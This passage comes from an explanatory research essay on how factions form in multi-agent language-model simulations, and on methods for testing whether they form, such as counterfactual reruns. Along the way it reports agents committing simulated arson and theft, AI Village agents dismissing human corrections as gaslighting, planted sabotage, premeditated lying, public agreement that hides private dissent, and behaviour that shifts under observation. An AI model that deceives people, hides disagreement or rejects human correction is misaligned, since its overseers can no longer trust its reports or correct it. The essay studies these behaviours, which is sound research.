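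Akkil and colleagues draw a different lesson from the mixed world, which is that agents take on the norms of those around them. They call this normative drift. Their main example is Kade, who committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. In the mixed world, Flora burned down Kade's home and burned the library twice. On day ten, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from her twice. Emergence AI presents this on its web page as a safe agent learning unsafe norms from its peers.

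The evidence for that is thin. Kade committed three violations in 4,122 actions, and at that rate an agent would commit none in 1,826 actions about a quarter of the time. Chance is not the whole explanation, because the other nine agents in the Claude world also committed none. But all three of Kade's violations targeted the agent who had burned Kade's house. An agent that always retaliates against arsonists would look peaceful in a world without arson, even if it had learned nothing from other agents. Such retaliation fits the strategic account because it can deter further arson, but it could also be acting out a story, since revenge on an arsonist is a very old plot.

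The reverse effect was larger. Grok's agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in a world of their own and in 0.4% in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to a law-abiding majority, though elsewhere they call the same population a high-violation majority. The comparison is also flawed because the Grok agents in the mixed world played only three of the ten roles, which did not include Anchor or Flora, whose prompts invited confrontation. In the all-Grok world, which lasted four days, one punch also tended to lead to another, and a Grok agent has fewer fights to continue when its neighbours don't hit back.

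The total number of crimes in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the population may have developed some restraint. But according to Emergence AI's page, the levelling off came when seven of the ten agents died, which is enough to explain it.

### What the five worlds cannot separate

Akkil and colleagues varied only the language model. They did not remove personas, swap roles or change what a vote or a credit was worth. The payoff difference and the story difference in the mixed model from the three-agent example therefore stayed fixed, so their weights cannot be estimated separately from the data. Changing the language model could change either weight or both. Gemini's agents may have committed more crimes than Claude's because penalties influenced them less, or because they wrote more dramatic stories.

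Each world's figures come from one run. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and say that the overall character of each world was consistent, but they don't report how much the results varied between runs. For a partnership like Mira and Flora's, that variation matters most. If the two pair up in nine runs of ten, something in their prompts or situation brings them together, but if they pair up in only one, a chance remark may have started it.

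The researchers also built the platform, chose the representative runs and assigned labels such as "collapse" and "shared hallucination" by their own judgement. They warn against ranking models on these results, note that they used cheaper models rather than each developer's best, and have released their prompts and logs. The Grok version they used doesn't reason before acting, which may be part of why its agents turned hostile so quickly.

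### Groups that get on too well

*Personas in Groups* found that groups of language-model agents were more cohesive and less creative than human groups when playing Dungeons and Dragons, a game in which players act out characters in a shared adventure. The researchers measured both qualities in the text of 985 human games, then had agents replay seven of the games with the same characters, opening scene and turn order. Simply giving the agents personas did not close the gap. These results contrast with Emergence World, which might suggest that agents left to themselves quarrel.

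The agents were given characters in a role-playing game, yet they got along better than people playing the same characters, which is hard to explain if they were simply playing their roles. The most likely cause is the training that makes models agreeable. However, seven games is a small sample, and cohesive language is not a reliable sign of loyalty, since a group can argue throughout a game and still stay together.

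AI Village, run by the research group AI Digest, is a longer observation of agents at work. It began with four agents and now has 27, from several developers. They spend eight hours a day on shared goals such as raising money for charity. The agents go by their model names instead of invented characters, so their prompts give them less of a persona to act out. AI Village isn't a controlled experiment. In Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, Adam Binksmith of AI Digest compares it to an ecosystem that an anthropologist could visit.

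Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a project that gave agents opposing sides while they built a computer game. Each day every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a one became a saboteur who had to sneak a reference to an egg into the code. The others could vote out suspects. Some saboteurs gave themselves away in the group chat, and others were very reluctant to play the villain. The helpful character instilled by training overrode the assigned role. This counts against the idea that agents become whatever their prompt says, but it fits the version of the role-play account that Marks and colleagues defend, in which the helpful Assistant is itself the character.

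The votes are more revealing than the sabotage. DeepSeek mistook untidy indentation in GPT-5's code for a secret message about eggs, and the Village voted GPT-5 out. The agents also voted out Claude Code after it had a technical fault. An administrator confirmed that the fault was real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had falsely claimed to have problems.

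Neither incentives nor characters explain these majorities well. The agents gained nothing by expelling an innocent colleague, and no persona told them to distrust GPT-5. Kozobarich's explanation is that once a few agents share an interpretation, the others treat that agreement as evidence for it, and they save the conclusion to memory without the doubts. A group could form this way around any early suspicion, and last because its members remember having been right.

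The same process can set agents against the people in charge. The Village's agents once spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When humans told them it didn't exist, they took the correction for gaslighting. In a later history of the Village, one agent called this a "formative moment" in which the agents chose their collective experience over official pronouncements. The agents gained nothing from the dispute. The history reads like the founding legend of a movement, but it was written after the dispute, which began as a shared mistake.

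### Convincing transcripts and the reasons behind them

Critics of agent societies mainly complain that stories like these are easy to over-read. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to simulate human social behaviour. Fifteen of them relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable. Most drew their conclusions from a single run. The developers of Smallville, for instance, interviewed their agents and had crowd-workers rate how believable the answers were. This fairly tests whether agents seem lifelike, but an agent can give a lifelike account of a friendship whether it formed the friendship by following incentives or by acting out a story.

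They also make a point about simulations that predates language models. A simulation that produces a social pattern shows that its mechanism is enough to produce the pattern, but not that it is the only one that could. In older simulations, the researcher wrote the agents' rules and could at least say what the mechanism was. A language model's rules are encoded in billions of parameters, so the researcher has a result without a clear mechanism to explain it.

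Cost is one reason for single runs. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a modest simulation, in which 100 agents each have ten short interactions at each of 100 steps, costs about $5 on the cheapest OpenAI model of mid-2025 and $100 on a stronger one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 on the cheapest model and $100,000 on the stronger one (they give $500,000, which looks like an error).

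Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that developers mostly optimise and check agents for staying in character, which an agent can do perfectly while making its decisions in the wrong way. They add that much of what happens in a simulated society may come from parts of the program that nobody thinks of as social, particularly the scheduler, which sets when each agent acts, and the visibility rules, which determine what each agent sees. Such effects could easily arise in Emergence World. Agents can only speak face to face if they are in the same place, and if the first six supporters settle a vote, the order in which agents act may determine who appears to belong to the majority.

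They propose changing one component at a time, including some that should make no difference, and reporting the full distribution of outcomes rather than a selected transcript. One objection they consider is that better agents would make this unnecessary, because a society of sufficiently human-like agents would behave like a human one. They answer that even a perfect imitation of a person will behave strangely in a badly specified world. More human-like agents would also not settle whether factions follow incentives or act out stories, since such agents would be better at both.

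Defenders can reply that open-ended societies are meant to suggest hypotheses and should not be judged as proofs. Larooij and Törnberg largely agree, concluding that such simulations may be most useful early on, for exploring ideas before more conventional research. Emergence AI likewise says that its findings are examples and not causal claims, although it writes on the same page that agents "learn" unsafe norms from their peers. One advantage of open-ended worlds over the small games is that models are less able to tell what the researchers are testing, as Zhou and colleagues noted of Smallville.

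The reply works if someone tests the hypotheses. Emergence World suggests at least one worth testing, that agents ally with others on the same model. The vote logs are public, so a first check needs no new simulation. A researcher could count how often each pair in the mixed world voted the same way, and see whether pairs on the same model agreed more than pairs with similar roles or similar wealth. If they did, the cause would still be unclear, since two copies of a model may simply have the same opinions. The researcher could then assign the models to different characters, or restart the world from a point before Flora's first fire to see whether the same partners pair up again.

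## Rerunning a society with one thing changed

To find out why Mira and Flora paired up in Emergence World's mixed world, a researcher could return to a point before their partnership, change their prompts or the value of credits, and rerun the society many times. This method, called a counterfactual rerun, suits large societies because the researcher doesn't have to calculate what agents would gain from every possible alliance.

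### Saving and forking

The procedure has five steps:

1. Save the society's full state at a chosen moment, including every agent's memories, resources, relationships and unread messages.
2. Copy that state into two branches.
3. Change one item in one branch, such as what an alliance earns, and leave the other branch alone.
4. Run many copies of both branches for the same number of steps.
5. Compare who sides with whom, using a rule chosen in advance. For example, two agents might count as allies if they vote together in at least eight of the next ten votes.

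Software already exists for rerunning a simulated society with one thing changed. *WhatIf* (2026), a system for exploring policy simulations, saves each agent's position, decisions, messages and prompt history after every round. A researcher can choose a round, and the program copies everything up to that round into a new simulation and continues from there. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead rebuilds the state by starting again from the same personas and environment and replaying every recorded action up to the point where the new run branches off. It calls the decision model only after that point. In the paper's illustration, an eight-step simulation of spreading opinions splits after step 4 into one branch with a media campaign and one without.

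They argue that the campaign alone causes any later difference between the branches, because the branches share everything before it. This holds for the average over many runs but not for a single pair. Because language models sample their words, two copies without the campaign will also diverge. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that small differences in conversation can enter later prompts and abruptly shift a whole network of agents. Ye and colleagues, however, found that interaction dampens some disturbances. *RippleCP* (2026), which forks coding agents whose randomness the researchers can't control, notes that the difference between one pair of branches can even change sign.

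The unchanged branch therefore needs many runs too, and it should be saved and restored in the same way. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this for single agents that failed a task. It restores the agent to the point just before a suspect action, substitutes a better action and runs the agent from there five times. It then repeats the procedure with the original action. This second set of runs controls for the agent's chance of recovering without the substitution and for any effect of the restart. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) likewise resamples a decision with nothing changed, to measure how much the outcome varies by chance.

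### Measuring who changed sides

One simple measure of how much two runs differ is the share of agent pairs that are in the same faction in one run but not in the other. Suppose the factions are A, B, C and D, E, F in the first run, and C joins D, E and F in the second. Five of the 15 possible pairs change, because C is no longer with A or B and is now with D, E and F. The two runs therefore differ by 5/15, or 33%.

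Unchanged runs will also differ from one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two unchanged runs differ by 20% on average, while a changed run and an unchanged run differ by 45%. The extra 25 points suggest that the change mattered. If two unchanged runs differed by 43%, the 45% would be very weak evidence of an effect. The researcher should also compare the changed runs with one another, because an edit that only made factions more erratic would also increase the difference between changed and unchanged runs.

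To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher can shuffle the labels "changed" and "unchanged" among whole runs many times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

This measure does not show the direction of a change. If A could earn more with C but joined D, many pairs would change and the strategic account would still have failed. The researcher should also record the outcome on which the two accounts disagree, such as whether A and B belong to the same faction. The effect is the difference between the branches' averages on that outcome. If A and B stay together in 80% of unchanged runs and 50% of changed runs, the effect is a fall of 30 percentage points.

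### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect that fall with the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. These correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84. The average of the two rates is 65%, so the number of runs per branch is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.8 − 0.5)²

This comes to about 38.5, so each branch needs 39 runs of the whole society. Detecting a smaller effect would take far more runs, about 294 per branch for a fall from 80% to 70%.

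If the true rate of faction formation were 80% in the unchanged branch and 50% in the changed one, five runs of each would still produce at least as many factions in the changed branch about 24% of the time. Five runs per branch can be enough in a study like *ReplayRCA* if it averages over many different failures, but they are too few to judge one faction in one society.

It is tempting to count agents instead of runs, since a society of 100 agents seems to provide 100 observations. But those agents share a history. If a quarrel on day two splits the village, it affects everyone's alliances, and the village could have split differently had the quarrel not happened. Statisticians adjust for this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in agents' outcomes that comes from differences between runs. With m agents per run, the equivalent number of independent observations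 is:

(number of runs × m) / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, 39 runs of ten agents provide about 71 independent observations instead of 390, and one run of 1,000 agents provides about two. A researcher with only one run can't estimate ρ, because there is no second run to compare it with.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, avoid the problem by averaging over the players and rounds in each run before combining runs. A researcher studying factions can do the same by reducing each run to one value, such as whether A and B ended up together.

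All 78 runs in the example start from the same saved history, so they show only what the change does to that society on that day. A claim about societies in general requires forking several histories that developed independently. *CAMO* (2026), a system for finding causes in agent simulations, repeats its paired runs across several configurations. It counts a causal link as confirmed only if the effects are consistently nonzero and in the same direction.

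### Where to fork

The starting point can determine what the experiment measures. Suppose A and B have been allies for fifty days. Together they earn 12, while A and C would earn 8, and the personas mention no friendships. The researcher saves the society on day fifty, swaps the two values, and finds that A stays with B in nearly every run.

The alliance survives a change in payoffs in the late fork, but the fork doesn't show why. A's memory contains fifty days of promises to B, and the model may be continuing that text. A may also expect B to retaliate if it leaves, which would be consistent with the strategic account.

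Restarting from day one with the swapped values removes the promises, and it also lets events unfold differently by chance. B might insult A on day three in some runs, and C might go broke in others, so the outcomes will probably vary more. The restart also tests whether A and B would have become allies with the new payoffs, rather than whether their existing alliance depends on the old ones.

Forking just before the first promise is a reasonable compromise, because it keeps the earlier events but leaves out the alliance talk. If A and B become allies in only one of ten unchanged runs, the original alliance was mostly luck, and lowering its payoff can't make it much rarer.

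### Editing memory and payoffs separately

A late fork is more useful if the researcher edits the memories and the payoffs independently. The researcher leaves A's memories of its promises unchanged in half of the branches, and in the other half changes the names so that A remembers making the same promises to C.

| Remembered ally | Pair that earns more | Agent following payoffs | Agent continuing the transcript |
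|---|---|---|---|
| B | A and B | B | B |
| B | A and C | C | B |
| C | A and B | B | C |
| C | A and C | C | C |

The researcher can fit the earlier mixed model to these results, replacing the persona with remembered promises. B and C also need matching memories, or B will notice on day fifty-one that its ally has forgotten it. Keeping A's choice private, as in the earlier designs, would remove the threat of retaliation.

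*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes four kinds of edits to an agent's history. The paper is about single agents that fail at tasks, but the edits carry over to alliances. A researcher can repair the record (for example, by deleting a promise that B broke), attribute the same words to someone else, replace them with harmless text of the same length to control for prompt length, or insert an event that never happened.

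They also point out that editing a memory while leaving the world alone measures only the effect of what the agent reads, given the world as it is. If A and B built a shared granary during their alliance, and A's memory of the alliance is then erased, the granary contradicts what A remembers. To measure the alliance's total effect, the researcher has to fork the run from a point before the alliance began.

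Experiments on small models suggest that payoffs and visible history both affect cooperation. Liu and colleagues had copies of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters play 200-round games, and varied the payoffs and the number of past rounds shown in the prompt. For models at the last training stage they studied, showing forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 11 percentage points on average across six games. In the shared-pot game with forty past rounds shown, the same models contributed 42.2% of the time when each contributed unit returned 0.8 to its giver, and 31.4% when it returned 0.4. Showing more history therefore reduced cooperation about as much as halving this return did, although the first figure averages six games and the second comes from one.

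A longer record contains more evidence about whether partners can be trusted. A strategic agent would use that evidence, so the effect of a longer record isn't necessarily role-play. In another test, the researchers gave models identical past records and changed only whether the instructions described the round as the last or allowed for more. The models' choices depended on this difference, so the record alone did not determine them.

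Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an earlier experiment, *The Memory Curse*, in which replacing past rounds in memory with invented cooperative ones raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. Weaker models changed less. A memory effect that large could easily hide a response to payoffs in a fork made late in a run.

### World wars with different triggers

*War and Peace (WarAgent)* by Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) contains the best-known counterfactual reruns of alliances. Eight agents played the main powers of 1914. Each had a profile covering its country's leadership, army, resources, history, policy and public mood, and could propose alliances and treaties, mobilise or declare war. The researchers started each run from the beginning instead of branching from a partly completed one. Their main results come from a GPT-4 model released in November 2023.

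They ran the historical version, which begins with the assassination of the Austrian archduke, seven times without changing anything. In every run, war broke out and Britain allied with France, Germany with Austria-Hungary, and Russia with Serbia. But the main blocs differed in one run, when Britain and France joined Germany and Austria-Hungary against Russia and Serbia.

The researchers then replaced the assassination with other events, and ran each version three times:

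| Opening event | Runs with war |
|---|---|
| Assassination | 7 of 7 |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia fight over a strait | 2 of 3 |
| Germany sinks a British ship | 1 of 3 |
| "Today is sunny, and nothing special happened." | 0 of 3 |

The sunny-day runs clearly turned out differently from the assassination runs. If the opening event made no difference, the chance that all three peaceful runs among those ten would fall in the sunny group is 1 in 120. The difference is less clear for the naval incident, where the same calculation gives 1 in 15, and for the fight over the strait, where it gives 3 in 10.

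The alliances changed less than the wars did. In all three sunny-day runs, Britain, France, Russia and Serbia formed one bloc, and Germany and Austria-Hungary formed another. All eight powers mobilised but none attacked. Hua and colleagues conclude that a major war was bound to happen eventually, but runs that ended in peace don't support that conclusion. The instructions may also explain the blocs, because they led each agent to identify its potential allies and enemies before it acted, which gave it a reason to seek allies even on a sunny day.

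In another set of reruns, the researchers changed the countries themselves. Tripling France's army and cutting Germany's to a third did not noticeably change when Germany entered the war or whether France declared it. Similar changes to population and national income had no obvious effect either. But after the researchers removed the history of conflict between France and Germany, the two no longer fought each other directly. By default, the United States had an isolationist public and asked for non-intervention treaties. When the researchers gave it a confident, patriotic public instead, it sought alliances with Britain and France in the first round of all three runs.

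The alliances depended on the characters and hardly at all on the size of the armies, which supports the role-play account, but less strongly than it first appears. The agents could declare war but not fight battles, so a larger army may have had no consequences beyond the text of the profile. Removing the old conflict also removed a payoff, since France had lost a region with valuable iron mines. In a further version, the researchers changed America's stated policy from keeping "safe and rich" to pursuing influence, but this changed its goal, and a strategic agent would respond to that too.

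Hua and colleagues also tried to stop the model from recalling the real history. They replaced the countries' names, but mostly with labels such as Country B for Britain and Country F for France, and they kept "United States". When they restored the real names and also told agents to reproduce history, GPT-4's score for matching the historical alliances rose from 78 to 97 out of 100. Because both changed together, it's unclear how much of the gain came from the names alone.

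In a second check, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 108 examples about a world in which the First World War never happened. Its simulations still ended in a world war. This is some evidence against simple recall, but GPT-3.5's alliances had made little sense even before the extra training, and the invented examples may not outweigh everything else about 1914 in a model's training data.

### When runs repeat exactly

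If a simulated society always ran the same way from the same starting point, any difference between the original run and a rerun with one thing changed would have to come from that change. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado (2026), in *Deterministic Narrative Gravity*, come close to this repeatability with a historical simulation on their own hardware. Artai, an Iron Age warrior, wants to collect a repaired sword from Enko, a blacksmith, and often can't pay for it. The two agents exchange six turns of dialogue.

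The researchers used seven configurations of Google's Gemma models, with 4 to 31 billion parameters. They set the model to always output the most probable next token and reloaded it after every call. Repeated runs then matched exactly. When they left the model in memory between calls, runs with identical settings diverged on the second turn. With the same settings, two machines with the same type of graphics processor produced identical text, but a machine with a different type produced different text from the second turn.

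Narrative gravity is their term for an agent's tendency to settle into one dominant way of playing a scene, usually giving in to the other speaker. To counter it, they added a program that tracks how much pressure a character is under and inserts private thoughts, such as suspicion or anger, into its prompt. The characters ended up agreeing on something for the future, such as repairing Enko's roof, in 12 of the 21 sessions with this program and in none of the 21 without it.

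If models tend to settle quickly, a peaceful society may be acting out a story just as much as a divided one. But the result doesn't show that models tend to agree, because the researchers counted a scene as closed whether the characters completed the sale, one gave in, or one refused outright. Each scene also had only two characters and six turns, so factions couldn't form.

Exact repetition can't show how likely a faction is to form. Running the unchanged branch 39 times would produce the same history 39 times, which is only one observation. If the researcher edited the branch, the edit would certainly have caused any difference that followed, but a change as trivial as moving a comma might also have altered the history. The researcher therefore has to bring back some variation, for example by sampling the model's words with a different recorded random seed in each run, or by rewording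 the prompts without changing their content.

*Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should welcome unpredictability in agent societies instead of trying to control it. Comparing many runs can allow for that unpredictability, because it measures how often each outcome occurs and doesn't require every run to go the same way.

Exact repetition is more useful for testing whether the software restores a saved state correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a single-agent environment in which tools failed at random, and continued each one with a fixed script instead of a language model. In one test, five restored copies of each state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out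 the current position in the random number sequence. Once they included it, all 24 matched.

The researcher should therefore compare restored copies with the original run as well as with each other. If both branches contain the same mistake, the comparison between them can still be fair, but the results may not apply to the society in which the faction first appeared. The final scores in this test never differed, so a researcher who checked only those would have missed the error.

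### Hosted models, cost and broken stories

Most researchers use the strongest models through a company's servers, where they can't reload the model or choose the hardware. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact repetition may be impossible under these conditions, and they did not achieve it on the one service they tried. When exact repetition fails, the researcher has to show that restored and original runs produce similar outcomes on average.

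A provider may also update a model without announcing it. If the researcher runs all the unchanged copies in March and all the changed ones in April, an update could look like an effect of the payoffs. Alternating between the branches makes any update affect both. The researcher should also record the exact model version where the provider supplies one, and run a few more unchanged copies at the end to check whether their results have shifted.

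Cost is another obstacle. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a modest simulation costs $5 to $100, so the 78 runs in the example would cost $390 to $7,800. Testing all four combinations of memory and payoffs would double that. Forking late is cheaper because the shared history needs no new calls to the model. Forking at step 90 of 100, for example, leaves only ten steps to pay for. Saving the state takes little time. *RippleCP* took about 4 seconds on average to save a coding agent and 10 to restore one.

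The released logs from Emergence World might record enough actions to rebuild the mixed world as it was before Flora's first fire. A researcher would also need the live news and weather that the agents saw, and access to the same model versions.

A change that makes the story incoherent may be the hardest failure to detect. If A's memory records that nobody earns more than A and B, but the next prompt states that A would earn more with C, the model might ignore the new figure or treat it as a mistake or a sign of a test. The unexplained contradiction could then account for the result. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) cautions that changing one declared factor does not by itself establish a cause, and that researchers still have to state what else might explain the result.

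The researcher can check for contradictions by asking a fresh copy of the model whether the saved memories conflict with the new facts. The researcher can also add an event to the world that explains the change, such as a flood that closes the road between A's farm and B's and reduces what they earn together. But floods in stories often bring neighbours closer, so the unchanged branch should also have a flood, on a road that neither of them uses.

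## What agents' stated reasons and internal states show

An agent's private notes are evidence of why it acted, but they don't replace reruns. Suppose Petra writes in her notes that expelling Col will bring her six sacks of grain, then votes to expel Col. The same model wrote the notes and cast the vote, and it could have mentioned the grain because that is what a scheming clerk in a story would think about.

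### Sorting reasons into payoff talk and character talk

Researchers turn written reasons into data by sorting them into categories. For factions, the obvious categories are reasons about payoffs (points, survival, the risk of retaliation), such as "Half of Col's grain is six sacks", and reasons about character (loyalties, grudges, what sort of person the agent is), such as "My father would never forgive me for sparing him". "I have always known what grain is worth" could be either, so coders need a rule for such cases. They should also work without seeing how the agent voted, since knowing the vote would influence how they read the reasons.

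The players in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* wrote a short rationale before each of their nearly 32,000 moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two language models then coded 3,195 of these rationales for whether the player considered how long the match would last and whether it modelled its opponent. The coders agreed 84% of the time on match length and 87% on opponent modelling. These figures overstate how reliable the coding was, because two coders who each marked yes at random three-quarters of the time would agree 62.5% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was weaker on opponent modelling than on match length. One coder required an explicit guess about the opponent's strategy, while the other accepted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves.

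When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 coded rationales and cooperated in only one of those 146. GPT-4o mini mentioned it in three of ten rationales and cooperated every time. The paper uses such correlations to argue that the rationales are part of how the models decide. But the same correlations would appear if a model was already inclined to defect and then wrote a rationale to justify it.

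Gemini's single act of cooperation is more persuasive. It had calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, when the right answer was 1.33. Cooperation would have made sense in the longer match, so the error seems to have led Gemini to the wrong choice. Still, this is one case, and it mixes calculation with recall, since the same rationale recommended tit-for-tat because it "has proven to be highly effective" in such games.

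### Leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) collected about 780,000 words of reasoning from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as they played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, declared an intention and then chose an action that could differ from it. Payne counted how often the models used ideas from strategic theory. Gemini treated its own unpredictability as a strategic tool in 29% of turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none.

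This sounds like reasoning about payoffs, but it may also come from the briefing, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Gemini wrote that it deliberately used its "intuitive with bravado" style, apparently quoting its own character description. Claude wrote that "my intellectual approach" might make it overconfident, and the other leader's profile calls him intellectual. Payne treats these remarks as self-awareness, but the models could equally have been commenting on the characters they were playing.

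Some of the other counts have the same problem. Payne found reasoning about a closing window of opportunity, such as "this opportunity may not come again", in all the games about a rising power. According to Claude's notes, the closing window was explicit in the scenario, so the count partly measures how often models repeated the prompt.

Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. The same briefings also produced rates of 29% for Gemini and 0% for GPT-5.2, so the briefings can't be the whole explanation. But Gemini may just be more inclined than GPT-5.2 to adopt an assigned persona. Splitting the 29% by leader would help test this. If Gemini praised unpredictability almost only when playing the unpredictable leader, the persona would be the more likely source.

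Payne also reports that GPT-5.2's choices did not always match its stated reasoning. In games without a deadline, it described its worsening position accurately but kept choosing restraint. With a deadline, its choices followed its reasoning much more closely. Its notes were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour unless the game had a deadline.

### Whether the reasons drive the choice

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. This could happen in many ways in an agent society. For example, if Petra always votes against the first villager on the list but says each vote is about the grain, her explanations leave out the effect of the list order. More detailed explanations are not necessarily more reliable. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites a finding that elaborate reasoning makes a model's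 errors harder for people to detect.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used poker to separate whether agents do what they say they have decided from whether that decision follows from their reasoning. When agents had to state their decision on a labelled line, their action contradicted it in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. This consistency is easy to achieve, since the agent gave the action just after stating the decision. But when a program tried to find the decision in free text, the apparent mismatch for Haiku was 26%, because the program confused options the agent had considered with the one it chose. Someone coding alliances could easily make the same error by reading "I could side with Wim, but Col is stronger" as a decision to side with Wim.

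The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. Wang had Haiku write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify staying in, the rule for choosing and its decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance, needed only 17%, and restated a rule that required it to raise, but then called. Wang found 218 such decisions, where the estimates were plausible but the decision broke the rule. In 99.5% of them, Haiku was more cautious than the rule required. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such decisions from 13.9% to 6.8% of the total.

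Haiku could do the arithmetic, so miscalculation doesn't explain such a one-sided bias. It may have considered the rule too crude for a weak-looking hand, or it may have acted from a trained habit of caution. Either way, a coder who saw the correct odds in its notes and recorded "payoff talk" would have missed why Haiku played as it did. The pattern varies by model, since broken rules made up a third of Haiku's classifiable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek's.

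Plans written before a choice are better evidence than explanations written after it. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted, for ten rounds in each of six games. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan. In a game where one player has to volunteer at a cost, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaches were in the plan, so it apparently decided on most of them later.

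Agents can plan a lie that earns them less than keeping their word would. In a game where diners split the bill equally, each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Llama agents broke their word 98.4% of the time by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, compared with 2.00 for GPT-5.2 agents, who nearly always ordered the expensive meal. The Llama agents' private plans show that they intended to deceive, but self-interest doesn't explain why, since any one of them could have earned more by ordering the expensive meal as announced.

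The procedure may also encourage deception, because agents must give their intended action and planned announcement separately, which suggests that the two might differ. Shi and colleagues caution that the plan is generated text and call their measure self-reported premeditation.

A more direct test is to edit the agent's reasoning and let it finish. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting reasoning short, rewording it or inserting mistakes. In Petra's case, the experimenter would change "Col has twelve sacks" to "Wim has twelve sacks" in her notes and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If she still votes against Col, that sentence didn't determine her vote. If she switches to Wim, the sentence affected her vote, but perhaps only because a model tends to continue from whatever its notes say.

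### Public agreement and private doubt

Factions depend on what members say to each other, so a gap between public and private statements could show whether loyalty is real. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in 750 debates between pairs of agents about a promotion at work, endorsing a bill or submitting a manuscript. On each turn, an agent took a side once off the record and once in public. Only the public statement entered the shared history, so the agent didn't see its private answer when it wrote the public one.

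With no further context, the first agent's two answers disagreed 2.8% of the time. The researchers then added a reason to please the other agent, either a past event such as a favour or a future dependence such as a grant. The rate rose to 39.9%. Here are the rates for each model:

| Model | No added context | Past reason to agree | Future reason to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
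| Grok 4 | 0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

When the added context supported the position the agent's role already favoured, the rate was only 0.5%, so extra text alone did not cause the gap. Some agents also mentioned the pressure. In the promotion case, one said off the record that it had agreed in public partly to "honor my sponsor's influence", although it still found the evidence insufficient.

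We would expect this from a strategist, who would hide disagreement from someone with power over its career. But the behavior is also familiar from stories, such as those of the junior colleague who agrees in the meeting and complains afterward, or Iago, who flatters Othello and tells the audience what he really intends. A prompt that describes a powerful patron and then offers a confidential channel comes close to setting up such a scene. The agents also had nothing to gain under the rules of the debate, because the prompt set no reward and the careers and grants existed only in the text.

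An agent following incentives should care about a past favour mainly for what it implies about the future. Yet the average gap was larger with a past reason (about 46%) than with a future one (about 34%). This slightly favours role-play, but the past sponsor might still have influence, and the two kinds of text may not have been equally forceful. A cleaner test would give the patron real control over points and, in half the runs, have the experimenter announce that the points had already been awarded and could not change. An agent following incentives should then give its real opinion in public, while one playing a deferential junior might keep agreeing.

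An agent's private answer doesn't show what the model believes either, as Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues stress. The phrase "off the record" is itself part of the prompt. In 100 debate sessions, *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that agents' language changed with what the prompt said about monitoring, and was more formal for human observers than for automated ones. Private statements are still useful for checking whether a faction is as united as it appears. If half of a bloc objects off the record, the experimenter can run a secret ballot to see whether its members still vote together.

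### Persona directions inside the model

Researchers can also look past the text. As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as long lists of numbers, called activations. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to character traits. They prompted two small open-weight models to show a trait, such as malice or flattery, and then to avoid it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction, v. Adding a multiple of it while the model writes changes its behaviour:

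new activation = old activation + α × v

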